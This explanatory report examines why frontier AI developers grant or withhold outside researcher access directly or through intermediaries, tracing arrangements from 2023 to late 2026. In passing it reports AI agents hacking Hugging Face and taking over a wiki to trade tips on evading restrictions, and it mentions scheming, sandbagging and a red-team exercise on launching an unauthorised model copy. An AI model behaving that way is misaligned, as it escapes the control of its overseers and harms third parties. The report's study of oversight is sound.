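# Why AI Developers Use or Avoid Intermediaries for Outside Researcher Access

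## What an access intermediary does and what a developer weighs

Outside researcher access allows people who do not work for an AI company to study that company's models. It matters most at frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies keep their leading models closed. The weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to run, stay on machines the company controls, and outsiders send in text and get text back. A researcher who wants to see more than that, or to see a model before its release, has to ask the company for access.

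A developer can handle outside researchers' access requests itself or let an independent body take over part of the job. That body is an access intermediary if it checks applicants, hosts the model, supervises the work, runs the tests or reports on them.

### Why research on a closed model needs permission

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) set out the general case for outside scrutiny when developers had only begun to invite outsiders in. Users, civil society groups and governments all make decisions about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and they need information that does not come only from the developer. Developers may misstate what they know, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years. They may also miss things, because a model can behave in a vast number of ways and a company has some incentive not to look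 too hard. The paper also warns that outside scrutiny can be worse than none if it creates a false sense of security, as at Enron, where the external auditors depended on management and failed to report the fraud.

Three years later, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* still described safety claims as resting entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they had selected. This slightly overstates the case, since government institutes have also tested models, but companies do mostly choose who evaluates their models.

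Buying a subscription does not get a researcher around this. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and found that their terms of service ruled out much of the work that exposes flaws, such as getting a model past its own safeguards. A company could close the account of anyone who tried, or sue. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, though this evidence comes from the authors' own circle. It adds that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, and that researchers were deterred largely by not knowing whether the terms would be enforced. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five providers' November 2025 terms and concluded that research on breaching safeguards would still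 violate them. OpenAI's terms allowed national security uses only after the company's review, but the researchers found no link to any review process.

For an unreleased model there is no account to buy in the first place.

What a researcher can learn then depends on the depth of access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, matched kinds of access to the methods each makes possible. Black-box access means writing inputs and reading outputs, which is enough to run a standard set of test questions or to try by hand to provoke a harmful answer. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the intermediate values a model computes on its way to an answer), the gradients (which show how the result would shift if one of those numbers changed slightly) and the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further. With gradients, a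 researcher can search systematically for an input that makes the model fail. Activations help to trace a behaviour to the mechanism behind it, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the model has but does not normally show. Grey-box access falls between the two and can include, for example, the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word.

Two other categories in that paper are relevant to intermediaries. "Outside-the-box" access gives a researcher the training data, documentation, and the developer's internal test results. "De facto white-box" access lets a researcher run any analysis on a model's internals through an interface, without being able to copy the weights. If that works, a developer can offer outsiders more than a chat window without handing over the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) includes among its unsolved questions how to reconcile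 such deep access with fears of theft and misuse.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers often give even invited evaluators only black-box access, for days rather than weeks. Evaluators who can test only the released product are even worse off, because its safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do.

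### The decisions bundled in "access"

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, argued that access deserves study as its own governance question. They defined it as which groups should get which styles of access to which parts of a model, and under what circumstances. They warned that a company cannot take back weights it has released, and that being too restrictive may delay safety research while models are still fairly harmless.

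A developer considering an intermediary must decide who gets access, what they can access, who supervises the work, who may publish the results, who pays, and who is responsible for any harm. It can delegate some of these decisions and keep others. For example, a developer might let a university choose the researchers but still insist on reading every paper before publication. Anderljung and colleagues made a similar list of things a developer must partly give up for scrutiny to be independent. The most important is control over granting access, because whoever has it "holds de-facto veto power" over the research. A developer that delegates every other decision but keeps this one can still block the research.

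Of the decisions involved in access, public documents are vaguest about who is responsible for harm. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) coded the published terms of ten academic access programs, six of them run by developers. Nine programs stated who was eligible, but five did not state who was liable according to one coding pass, and seven did not according to the other. The sample is small, AI models assisted with the coding, and several of the programs give scientists AI as a tool for their own work rather than opening the model itself to study.

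Who makes each of the six decisions depends on which of four routes is used. In an in-house program, the developer selects outside researchers and sets their terms. A contracted assessor tests the developer's models or practices under an agreement and does not admit other researchers. A broker vets and admits researchers from other organisations. A government body has public funding and sometimes legal powers. It usually tests models itself, though it could also act as a broker. The table shows the typical division, but actual contracts may differ.

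| Decision | In-house program | Contracted assessor | Broker | Government body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Developer picks among applicants | Developer picks the assessor | Broker picks, within agreed limits | Agency sends its own staff |
| Depth of access | Developer decides | Contract | Agreement covering all the broker's researchers | Negotiation or law |
| Supervision | Developer | Assessor, inside the developer's security rules | Broker | Agency |
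| Publication | Developer's terms | Contract | Agreement between broker and developer | Agency, within secrecy rules |
| Payment | Developer, often in usage credits | Developer or the assessor's funders | Unsettled: developers, charities or the state | Taxpayers |
| Answering for misuse | Researcher, where the terms cover it | Contract | Broker, in Longpre and colleagues' design | Agency |

### One request, four routes

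Suppose a university team wants to study a model that its developer has not yet released. The team wants to know whether the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and to find out, they need to record its activations over two months.

Under an in-house program, the research team fills in the developer's application form. The best-known programs, such as OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, give researchers credits for using models, so a request to examine the internals of an unreleased model is unusual. The company may decline the request or not reply. Longpre and colleagues reported that programs often failed to notify applicants of rejections, and that researchers had a strong impression that knowing employees helped. If the company approves the request, the team works through the developer's interface and on the developer's terms. The company whose model is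 under study also decides whether the team gets a second project.

If the developer relies on a contracted assessor, the team has no channel for its request, because the contract covers only the assessor's staff. The team could offer its method to the assessor, who might run it if the agreed scope allows. Alternatively, a team member might join as a subcontractor, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* where a single assessor lacks the expertise. The team's question may be answered, but probably by someone else, and outsiders will find it hard to judge the conditions under which that work was done. Brundage and colleagues describe such agreements as bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, with the developer able to influence timing, scope and publication.

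An embedded assessor, whose staff work inside the developer with some of its internal tools and records, would be well placed to record activations, since no data would have to leave the developer's premises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for this form. More than a hundred signatories backed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators have full editorial control and that their pay not depend on what they find. It is uncertain how much of this developers will grant. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised.

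With a broker, the developer would sign one agreement setting out the kinds of access it allows, and research teams would apply to the broker. The broker would check who the applicants are, why they want access, whether they are competent, what conflicts of interest they have and how well they protect data. Longpre and colleagues proposed a version in which universities, charities or a public body authorise researchers. The developer could trace all usage to the authorising organisation's keys, and that organisation would be responsible for any misuse of those keys. Their precedent was the University of Michigan's role as go-between for research on Meta's social media data.

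That design was meant for released systems. The team's request needs something closer to the central hub described earlier in *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide which capabilities to open to whom. Shevlane also described a lighter arrangement in which the researcher submits an analysis tool, the developer runs it on the model, and only the results come back. A broker could check the team's code before it runs and the output before the team receives it. The process is weakest at the start, because the developer chooses its brokers and which models they can access. Longpre and colleagues themselves warned that companies might pick very few partners or leave out their critics.

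A government body would most likely test the model itself. Brundage and colleagues credit the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. The team could suggest its experiment to one of these bodies or lend it a staff member. The state could instead broker access for outside researchers. Longpre and colleagues thought the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US scheme that shares computing and other resources with researchers, was a natural place for a pilot.

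A government intermediary still needs the developer's consent. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. In the United States, however, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from the same two developers. If that control extends to researchers, the developer's approval would no longer be enough for the team to get access.

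### The developer's comparison

A developer deciding between an intermediary and its own program can set the gains from switching against the losses. It has reason to prefer the intermediary when

L + V + R + B > F + S + P

Each letter stands for a difference from the in-house program. On the left, L is protection from liability and blame, both when a researcher misuses access and when a model causes harm that an outside check might have caught. V is the vetting cost the developer saves. R is regulatory credit, meaning any easier treatment the developer earns from a public authority by granting access. B is the added credibility of findings from researchers the developer did not choose. On the right, F is the control the developer loses over findings, S is the exposure of trade secrets and security-sensitive details, and P is any benefit its own program would have brought, such as an early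 look at useful results.

This comparison helps organize the question, but nobody has measured the benefits and harms, and no common unit exists for comparing an avoided lawsuit with a leaked training method. The same factor can even be either one. An outside assessor's report may help a developer in court by showing that it took care, which Brundage and colleagues count among the benefits of auditing. Opponents may also use the report as evidence against the developer. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court's order that the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. They also argue that outside evaluators under strict rules could in some respects endanger secrets less than employees, who may be free to leave for a competitor.

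The terms also depend on each other. A developer can keep F small by reserving a publication veto, the right to stop a report from appearing. But readers who know about the veto will discount any favourable report, so B shrinks too. A developer that keeps this kind of control therefore cannot expect to gain full credibility from the research.

How much each consideration matters also depends on the access route. A contracted assessor doesn't admit other researchers, so it saves the developer little of the work of screening university teams, whereas a broker exists largely to save that work. Regulatory credit probably matters most with a government body, or with an assessor whose reports a regulator accepts.

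Finally, the developer can refuse everyone. The inequality compares only two ways of granting access, so an intermediary must also be better than refusal. In an invented example, refusing is worth zero to the developer, an in-house program is worth minus three, and a broker is worth minus one. The inequality holds because the broker is better than the in-house program, but the developer still refuses. Charnock and colleagues observe that while assessment stays voluntary, it can expose well-intentioned companies to reputational and legal risk and shield those that stay out. Refusal can also harm a company if customers or governments hold it against the company, and where that harm is large, even a burdensome form of access may be worth granting.

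Developers can also make different choices for different kinds of access. A company can run its own program for black-box work on released models, bring in an assessor for its internal safeguards, and decline a university team's request for two months of access to activations.

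## The access arrangements developers have chosen since 2023

Since 2023, frontier developers have given outsiders access to unreleased models mainly through two of the four routes, contracted assessors and government bodies. For the first few years, most of this work was short tests of nearly finished models. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting assessors work inside their companies.

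### Tests before release

OpenAI traces its practice of outside testing to GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sorts this testing into three kinds. Some organisations run their own evaluations on early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before its release. Others review OpenAI's methods. Individual experts try the model on tasks from their own field and report back through surveys. OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result.

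OpenAI gave these assessors the version meant for the public by default, and more access where it thought a test needed it. For GPT-5, groups working on biological and cyber risks tested the model both with and without its safeguards, and several organisations could read its chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers. That text can show that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, which might not be clear from its answers alone.

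Assessors had a narrower job in the methods reviews. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model with public weights, it fine-tuned the model for harmful uses to estimate what a malicious user could get out of it. It asked outside assessors to check this procedure rather than repeat it, because few organisations outside the large developers have the infrastructure for such fine-tuning. OpenAI chose what the assessors would look at, though their comments did change the final procedure.

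METR and Apollo Research appear repeatedly in this work. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Some of their early jobs were small, such as Apollo's test of OpenAI's fine-tuning interface before its launch. They also did not always get access before the public. The *GPT-4o system card* says that METR and Apollo assessed that model in 2024 after OpenAI had released its text version. METR also had to correct an impression that it was overseeing the industry. It wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

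Governments began to get access at about the same time. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several leading developers agreed in principle to let governments test new models before release. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced agreements that gave its AI Safety Institute access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it that October (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They ran a separate set of tests for each of four areas: biological abilities, cyber abilities, software-development abilities and how well the model's safeguards held.

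The list of testers grew over the next year. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named both government institutes, METR, Apollo and the security firm Pattern Labs as testers of its o3 model. The testers received early checkpoints as well as the versions OpenAI was considering for launch.

Although developers used more outside testers, those testers did not necessarily get more time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported METR's complaint that it had less time with o3 than with an earlier model, o1, and that more effort would probably have brought out higher performance. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. The problem persisted into 2026, when Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, an index of its evaluations.

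Developers also worked with outsiders on shared research questions. OpenAI and Apollo published tests for scheming and an early method for reducing it, described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models.

### From testing models to reviewing companies

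In late 2025 METR began to examine how developers reason about risk, as well as what their models can do. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, including redacted and unredacted drafts of the risk report. It also answered written questions and let METR interview staff.

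In February and March 2026 METR ran a larger exercise with four developers, which the podcaster Robert Wiblin named as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and told METR how it used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presented the exercise as one METR could repeat at intervals to assess companies, whether or not a new model was due. In related work, one red-teamer, a person who looks for weaknesses by playing the attacker, spent three weeks inside Anthropic. His task was to imagine himself as an evil version of Claude, Anthropic's model, and work out how to launch an unauthorised copy of an AI system without getting caught.

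These reviews did not always favour the developer. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the part of its February risk report about the danger of models automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the text and published an updated review to match. Four months later, Anthropic named METR as its example of an evaluator that should have far deeper access.

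### The Hugging Face incident and the September pledges

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Researchers later found that OpenAI had not disclosed an earlier episode in which its agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to exchange tips on evading restrictions. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes both incidents and the political alarm that followed. METR lists an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour among its publications.

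The incident exposed a weakness in testing only finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do serious damage while only the developer's staff are using it. The risk also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded assessor, so it stood to gain work from this argument, but the point about timing holds regardless.

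On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once (Amodei, 2026). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. He proposed the access as part of a wider plan to slow AI development, arguing that AI was increasingly speeding up the building of its successors and that the Hugging Face incident could have been catastrophic with more capable agents.

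The pledge came just after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, publicly resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Several of his colleagues had backed him.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access on the same day. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies had joined the broader call to slow down.

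Critics doubted from the start that METR could do what Amodei described. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR was too close to Anthropic, was too small, and had no authority the company could not revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges thought the rules that keep accountants independent of their clients would disqualify many METR staff. METR could hire more people and screen them for such ties, but it cannot give itself authority over Anthropic, and every voluntary arrangement since 2023 has the same weakness.

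### Anthropic's embedded assessors

Anthropic announced on October 15 that the METR team had started. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that Anthropic wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything behind them, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic also required evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially.

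EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received equipment and office space from Anthropic. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. According to Syzov (2026), who covered the announcement for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Amodei had promised permanent access.

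Anthropic named SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. It was also in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

METR published its first results, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5, three weeks after the announcement. The assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Later that month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed that legislation include embedded evaluators, which would mean companies could no longer decline them.

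### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as pilot assessors. Each has its own agreement and subject.

Apollo Research has the largest team whose size and schedule are public. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working within OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to align and control them. The team will look for signs that training rewards such behaviour and try to provoke it. It will also look for cases in OpenAI's internal use of its models and examine whether someone reading a model's reasoning would notice the behaviour. For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected models and checkpoints, the relevant training data, records from its monitoring systems, and conversations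 with some of its researchers.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a shorter and narrower assignment. Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff would spend six weeks on site from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure used to score it. They can use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and read selected tests and a large number of transcripts. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's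 board.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of METR's assignment. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed that METR will assess OpenAI's monitoring systems.

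Goodfire studies how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, a field called interpretability. It will analyse those workings to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. OpenAI said the findings are mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz says this looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its pilot adds less outside scrutiny than the other three.

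The table sets out the main arrangements since 2023.

| Developer | Date | Route | Who got in | Depth and duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From GPT-4, 2023 | Contracted assessors | Outside testing organisations | Early checkpoints, for short periods before release |
| Anthropic | 2024 | Government bodies | US and UK institutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, four areas |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Contracted assessors and government bodies | METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs, US and UK institutes | Early and near-final versions of o3; METR found the time short |
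| Anthropic | 2025 | Contracted assessor | METR | Report drafts, internal documents and staff interviews |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI | February to March 2026 | Contracted assessor | METR | Best internal models, raw chains of thought and non-public information |
| Anthropic | Early 2026 | Embedded assessor | One red-teamer | Three weeks inside the company |
| Anthropic | From October 2026 | Embedded assessor | Six METR staff | Tools close to those of internal risk teams; ongoing |
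| OpenAI | From November 2026 | Embedded assessor | Six Apollo staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; four months |
| OpenAI | From December 2026 | Embedded assessor | Transluce staff whom OpenAI approves | A handful of models and selected internal tests; six weeks |
| OpenAI | Announced November 2026 | Embedded assessor | METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run |
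| OpenAI | Announced November 2026 | Embedded assessor | Goodfire researchers | Model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Safety researchers quickly compared the pilots with Altman's words. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must first bring OpenAI in. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considered interviews important because employees can point out what assessors have overlooked.

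OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and could get official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that assessors had deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

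This answers only part of the criticism. Altman set a standard himself when he promised employee-like access, so the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain the gap. Transluce, which has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, states that its access is not comparable to that level. It also plans to document its working conditions against a standard the AI Evaluator Forum has already published. OpenAI can fairly say that these are pilots. The two organizations have agreed that a broader assessment should follow in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

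The dispute escalated on December 4. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." It also reported that Apollo had earlier said the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. The account is brief and secondhand, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI narrowed the agreement after signing it or the two sides had understood it differently.

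Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but considered them a retreat. He noted that OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement developers signed in late September, without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

### What other developers do

The embedded assessments described above all took place at Anthropic or OpenAI. Evidence about other developers is thinner and in some cases older.

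Google DeepMind has used some of the same assessors. It had partnered with Apollo by the end of 2024 (Apollo Research, 2024), and Apollo's list of evaluations includes Gemini 4 Argon. In early 2026, Google DeepMind and Meta both shared internal models with METR. That exercise went well beyond testing a finished product and took place without a public pledge from either company.

Apollo's update also mentioned a new partnership with Microsoft, but it is unclear what came of it. The four companies Wiblin named did not include xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, or any Chinese developer. Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, have published the weights of many of their models. Researchers with enough computing power can study those models in depth without asking anyone, but they cannot use public weights to study models still in training or how a company uses its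 models internally.

### Hand-picked assessors and missing brokers

No frontier developer in these arrangements let a broker decide who gets access. None of the three kinds of outside testing that OpenAI described in 2025 includes a broker. Its 2026 pilots move further from that model, because OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends. METR's exercise with four developers comes closest to a shared intermediary, since one organisation dealt with several companies under a common design. But METR did the work itself and did not arrange access for anyone else.

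In another arrangement close to brokering, the UK institute, a government body that tests unreleased models, hired Apollo Research to develop tests for deception. A broker would also have given Apollo's researchers, or anyone else who qualified, access to the models.

Developers have repeatedly chosen the same assessors. METR appears in five of the table's eleven rows, more than any other organisation, and when Anthropic and OpenAI added new organisations in 2026, they again chose them one by one. This does not show that developers prefer their own choices to a broker's, because using a broker may not have been an option. No developer is on record as turning down a capable broker, and it is not clear that any broker ready for this work has ever made an offer.

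Even assessors have been in short supply. Anthropic staff have argued in online discussions that no third party could yet perform a strong audit, while METR staff have answered that developers' unwillingness to share access was a bigger obstacle than METR's own capacity. Both groups had an interest in the answer they gave. Apollo's 2024 update slightly supports the Anthropic staff's view, since Apollo was still looking for long-term funding and its leaders spent much of their time raising it. If assessors with a few dozen staff struggled to fund themselves, a broker that had to vet and supervise many teams would probably have struggled more.

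The work of supporting outside researchers could produce the same pattern. Anthropic said that an early collaboration with METR took significant science and engineering support from the company. If each new group needs that kind of help, a developer will want to work with a few groups for a long time, even if it doesn't fear what others might find. A developer that worries about theft also has a legitimate reason to work with few outside organisations. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models in March 2026, and in May had probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes that they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

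### Incidents, rivals and the law

The order of events in 2026 suggests that incidents and rivals' promises influenced developers more than legislation did. Mowshowitz points out that no law forced OpenAI to admit anyone. Anthropic made its pledge less than two months after the July disclosure, and Amodei cited the incident as a reason. OpenAI matched the pledge within the day.

In his November essay, Amodei describes how one company's promise can put pressure on others. He recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which Anthropic practice had persuaded them to join. After a few had done so, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice. He is not a neutral judge of his own strategy, but recruitment is a plausible reason for Altman's fast answer. In the previous section's comparison, a rival's pledge adds to the disadvantages of refusing.

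The sequence has at least two other explanations. One is that the incident may have brought forward something Anthropic was going to do anyway. Developers were already giving outsiders deeper access before July. METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports for most of a year, a red-teamer had spent three weeks inside the company, and four developers had shared their best internal models.

The other explanation is that developers were responding to legislation they expected. Nolan reported that US politicians were discussing urgent regulation when Amodei published his essay. A company that expects a mandate may act early to shape it, and in the same essay Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other developers. Both companies also signed the Accord before they announced any of the embedded teams that followed the September pledges. By then it was no longer possible to distinguish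 a rival's pressure from the government's.

Rivalry also seems to have affected OpenAI's announcements more than the access it granted. Altman matched Amodei's promise the same day. Two months later, OpenAI had agreed to limited pilots, while METR staff at Anthropic already had broad access to internal tools and had published a report. A public promise requires little of a company at first, and outsiders cannot easily judge whether the company has kept it until assessors describe the conditions they worked under.

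### Who chooses the question

Another possibility is that developers grant deep access only when they have chosen the question. OpenAI's record fits this fairly well. In the gpt-oss review, it showed assessors detailed internal methods because it wanted those methods checked. In 2026 it said it based each pilot's access on what the evaluation needed, and it assigned each assessor a subject. Goodfire can examine models' internals, the deepest kind of access, for work that OpenAI's own researchers will use.

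Anthropic's record fits the idea less well. METR's team has a broad assignment to assess the company's risks, incidents and practices, which it received after publishing a review that found fault with Anthropic's reasoning. An earlier case also counts against the idea. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research wrote that he was working as a contractor at Anthropic to get employee-level access to its models. His project, most of which he had already done at Redwood, examined whether Claude would scheme, an awkward question for its developer.

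Choosing a question and answering it are also hard to separate. Under METR's agreement with OpenAI, the company picked the training run and METR picks what to look for in it. A developer can give an assessor this freedom and still withhold the most troubling evidence, if that evidence is in another run. Von Arx's complaint about Slack concerns the same problem, since assessors who cannot see what employees are discussing may not know which question to ask.

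Narrow access is also ordinary security practice. Careful companies give visitors and most employees only the access their tasks require. If OpenAI followed this practice, it would need to define a researcher's task before deciding what access to grant, and the result would look the same as an attempt to steer the findings.

The requests a developer turns down would be better evidence for distinguishing these motives than the agreements it signs. If OpenAI refused an assessor who had met its security conditions and asked for no extra staff time, security concerns and the cost of staff time would be poor explanations. Such refusals have mostly stayed private, but Transluce has said that it will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. A developer could also be offered a well-funded broker with strong security, and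 its response would show whether the lack of such a broker had been its only reason for not using one.

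## Delegated vetting as protection from liability and blame

A well-funded broker could help a frontier developer with applications and also offer to take responsibility for the researchers it admits. In the first section's comparison, this offer is part of L, protection from liability and blame. Its value depends on what harm a researcher can do to the developer, and on whether victims, regulators and courts would accept that someone else was at fault.

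### How a researcher can cost a developer

Misuse is the most serious risk. A researcher may need a model with reduced safeguards to measure how much it would help a criminal, and could then use it to commit a crime. Anyone harmed might sue the developer for negligence, or failure to take reasonable care. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis of harm involving AI agents, predicts that developers will face a stricter standard than ordinary users because they are experts, and adds that they may owe this care to the general public as well as to their customers.

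The developer could reply that the criminal's own act broke the chain of causation. The paper raises this defence for users who jailbreak a model (get past its safeguards). The defence is weaker when the criminal is an admitted researcher, because the developer reduced the safeguards itself and its vetting shows that it foresaw misuse. If a broker did the vetting, the victim could no longer argue that the developer picked the wrong person, but could still argue that the developer should have noticed what that person was doing.

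Researchers studying how people use a model may need real conversations containing personal data, and privacy law can hold a company responsible for those data even after the company shares them. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal found in 2024 that Facebook had breached its duty to safeguard data by failing to monitor third-party apps adequately, according to a Canadian Press report on PogoWasRight. A lawyer quoted in National Magazine thought the ruling raised the standard of diligence that companies must apply to business partners. A broker could carry out some of that diligence, but if the data also passed through the broker's systems, they could leak from there too.

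A developer accused of favouritism risks mainly blame rather than liability. Developers have no obligation to admit a given researcher or to explain a refusal, as Longpre and colleagues point out, so a rejected applicant usually has no grounds to sue. A broker helps most with this kind of accusation, because the developer can truthfully say that it did not choose the researchers. That answer is less convincing if it chose a broker known to avoid the developer's critics.

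A researcher's accurate findings can also increase a developer's legal risk. If the researcher reports a danger and the developer releases the model anyway, a later victim can show that the developer had notice of the defect. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing fault in AI systems, compares this to an old rule that tugboat operators had a duty to listen for weather warnings once radio receivers were available, whatever the industry's custom. The paper argues that the availability of safety logs and risk assessments likewise creates a duty to act on them. Courts may not adopt this proposed reasoning.

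Using a broker does little to protect a developer from liability for what it knows, since the researchers' reports are useful only if they reach the developer. Refusing all outside research would prevent such reports, but it carries its own legal risk. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes third-party auditing as part of an emerging industry standard, and a developer that falls below the standard is easier to call careless. The paper also cites the *Bolam* case, under which a professional who follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of opinion is not negligent, provided the practice withstands logical scrutiny. Using brokers is not an accepted practice among frontier developers, so it currently makes little difference to a developer's position under this rule.

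### The limits of handing over a duty

American law gives some protection to a company that delegates, because a company that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence. In a case about a patient who climbed over a set of rails and fell, available on FindLaw, a New York appeals court sorted the exceptions into three groups: the hirer's negligence in selecting, instructing or supervising the contractor, inherently dangerous work, and duties the law does not allow the hirer to delegate. Courts have read these exceptions broadly. LawShelf, a legal education site, reports that some experts now see the general rule as little more than a preamble to its exceptions.

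A broker might not count as a contractor, particularly if a charity or government pays it. Courts would then have to reason by analogy, but the exceptions still give a fair idea of the arguments a developer would face.

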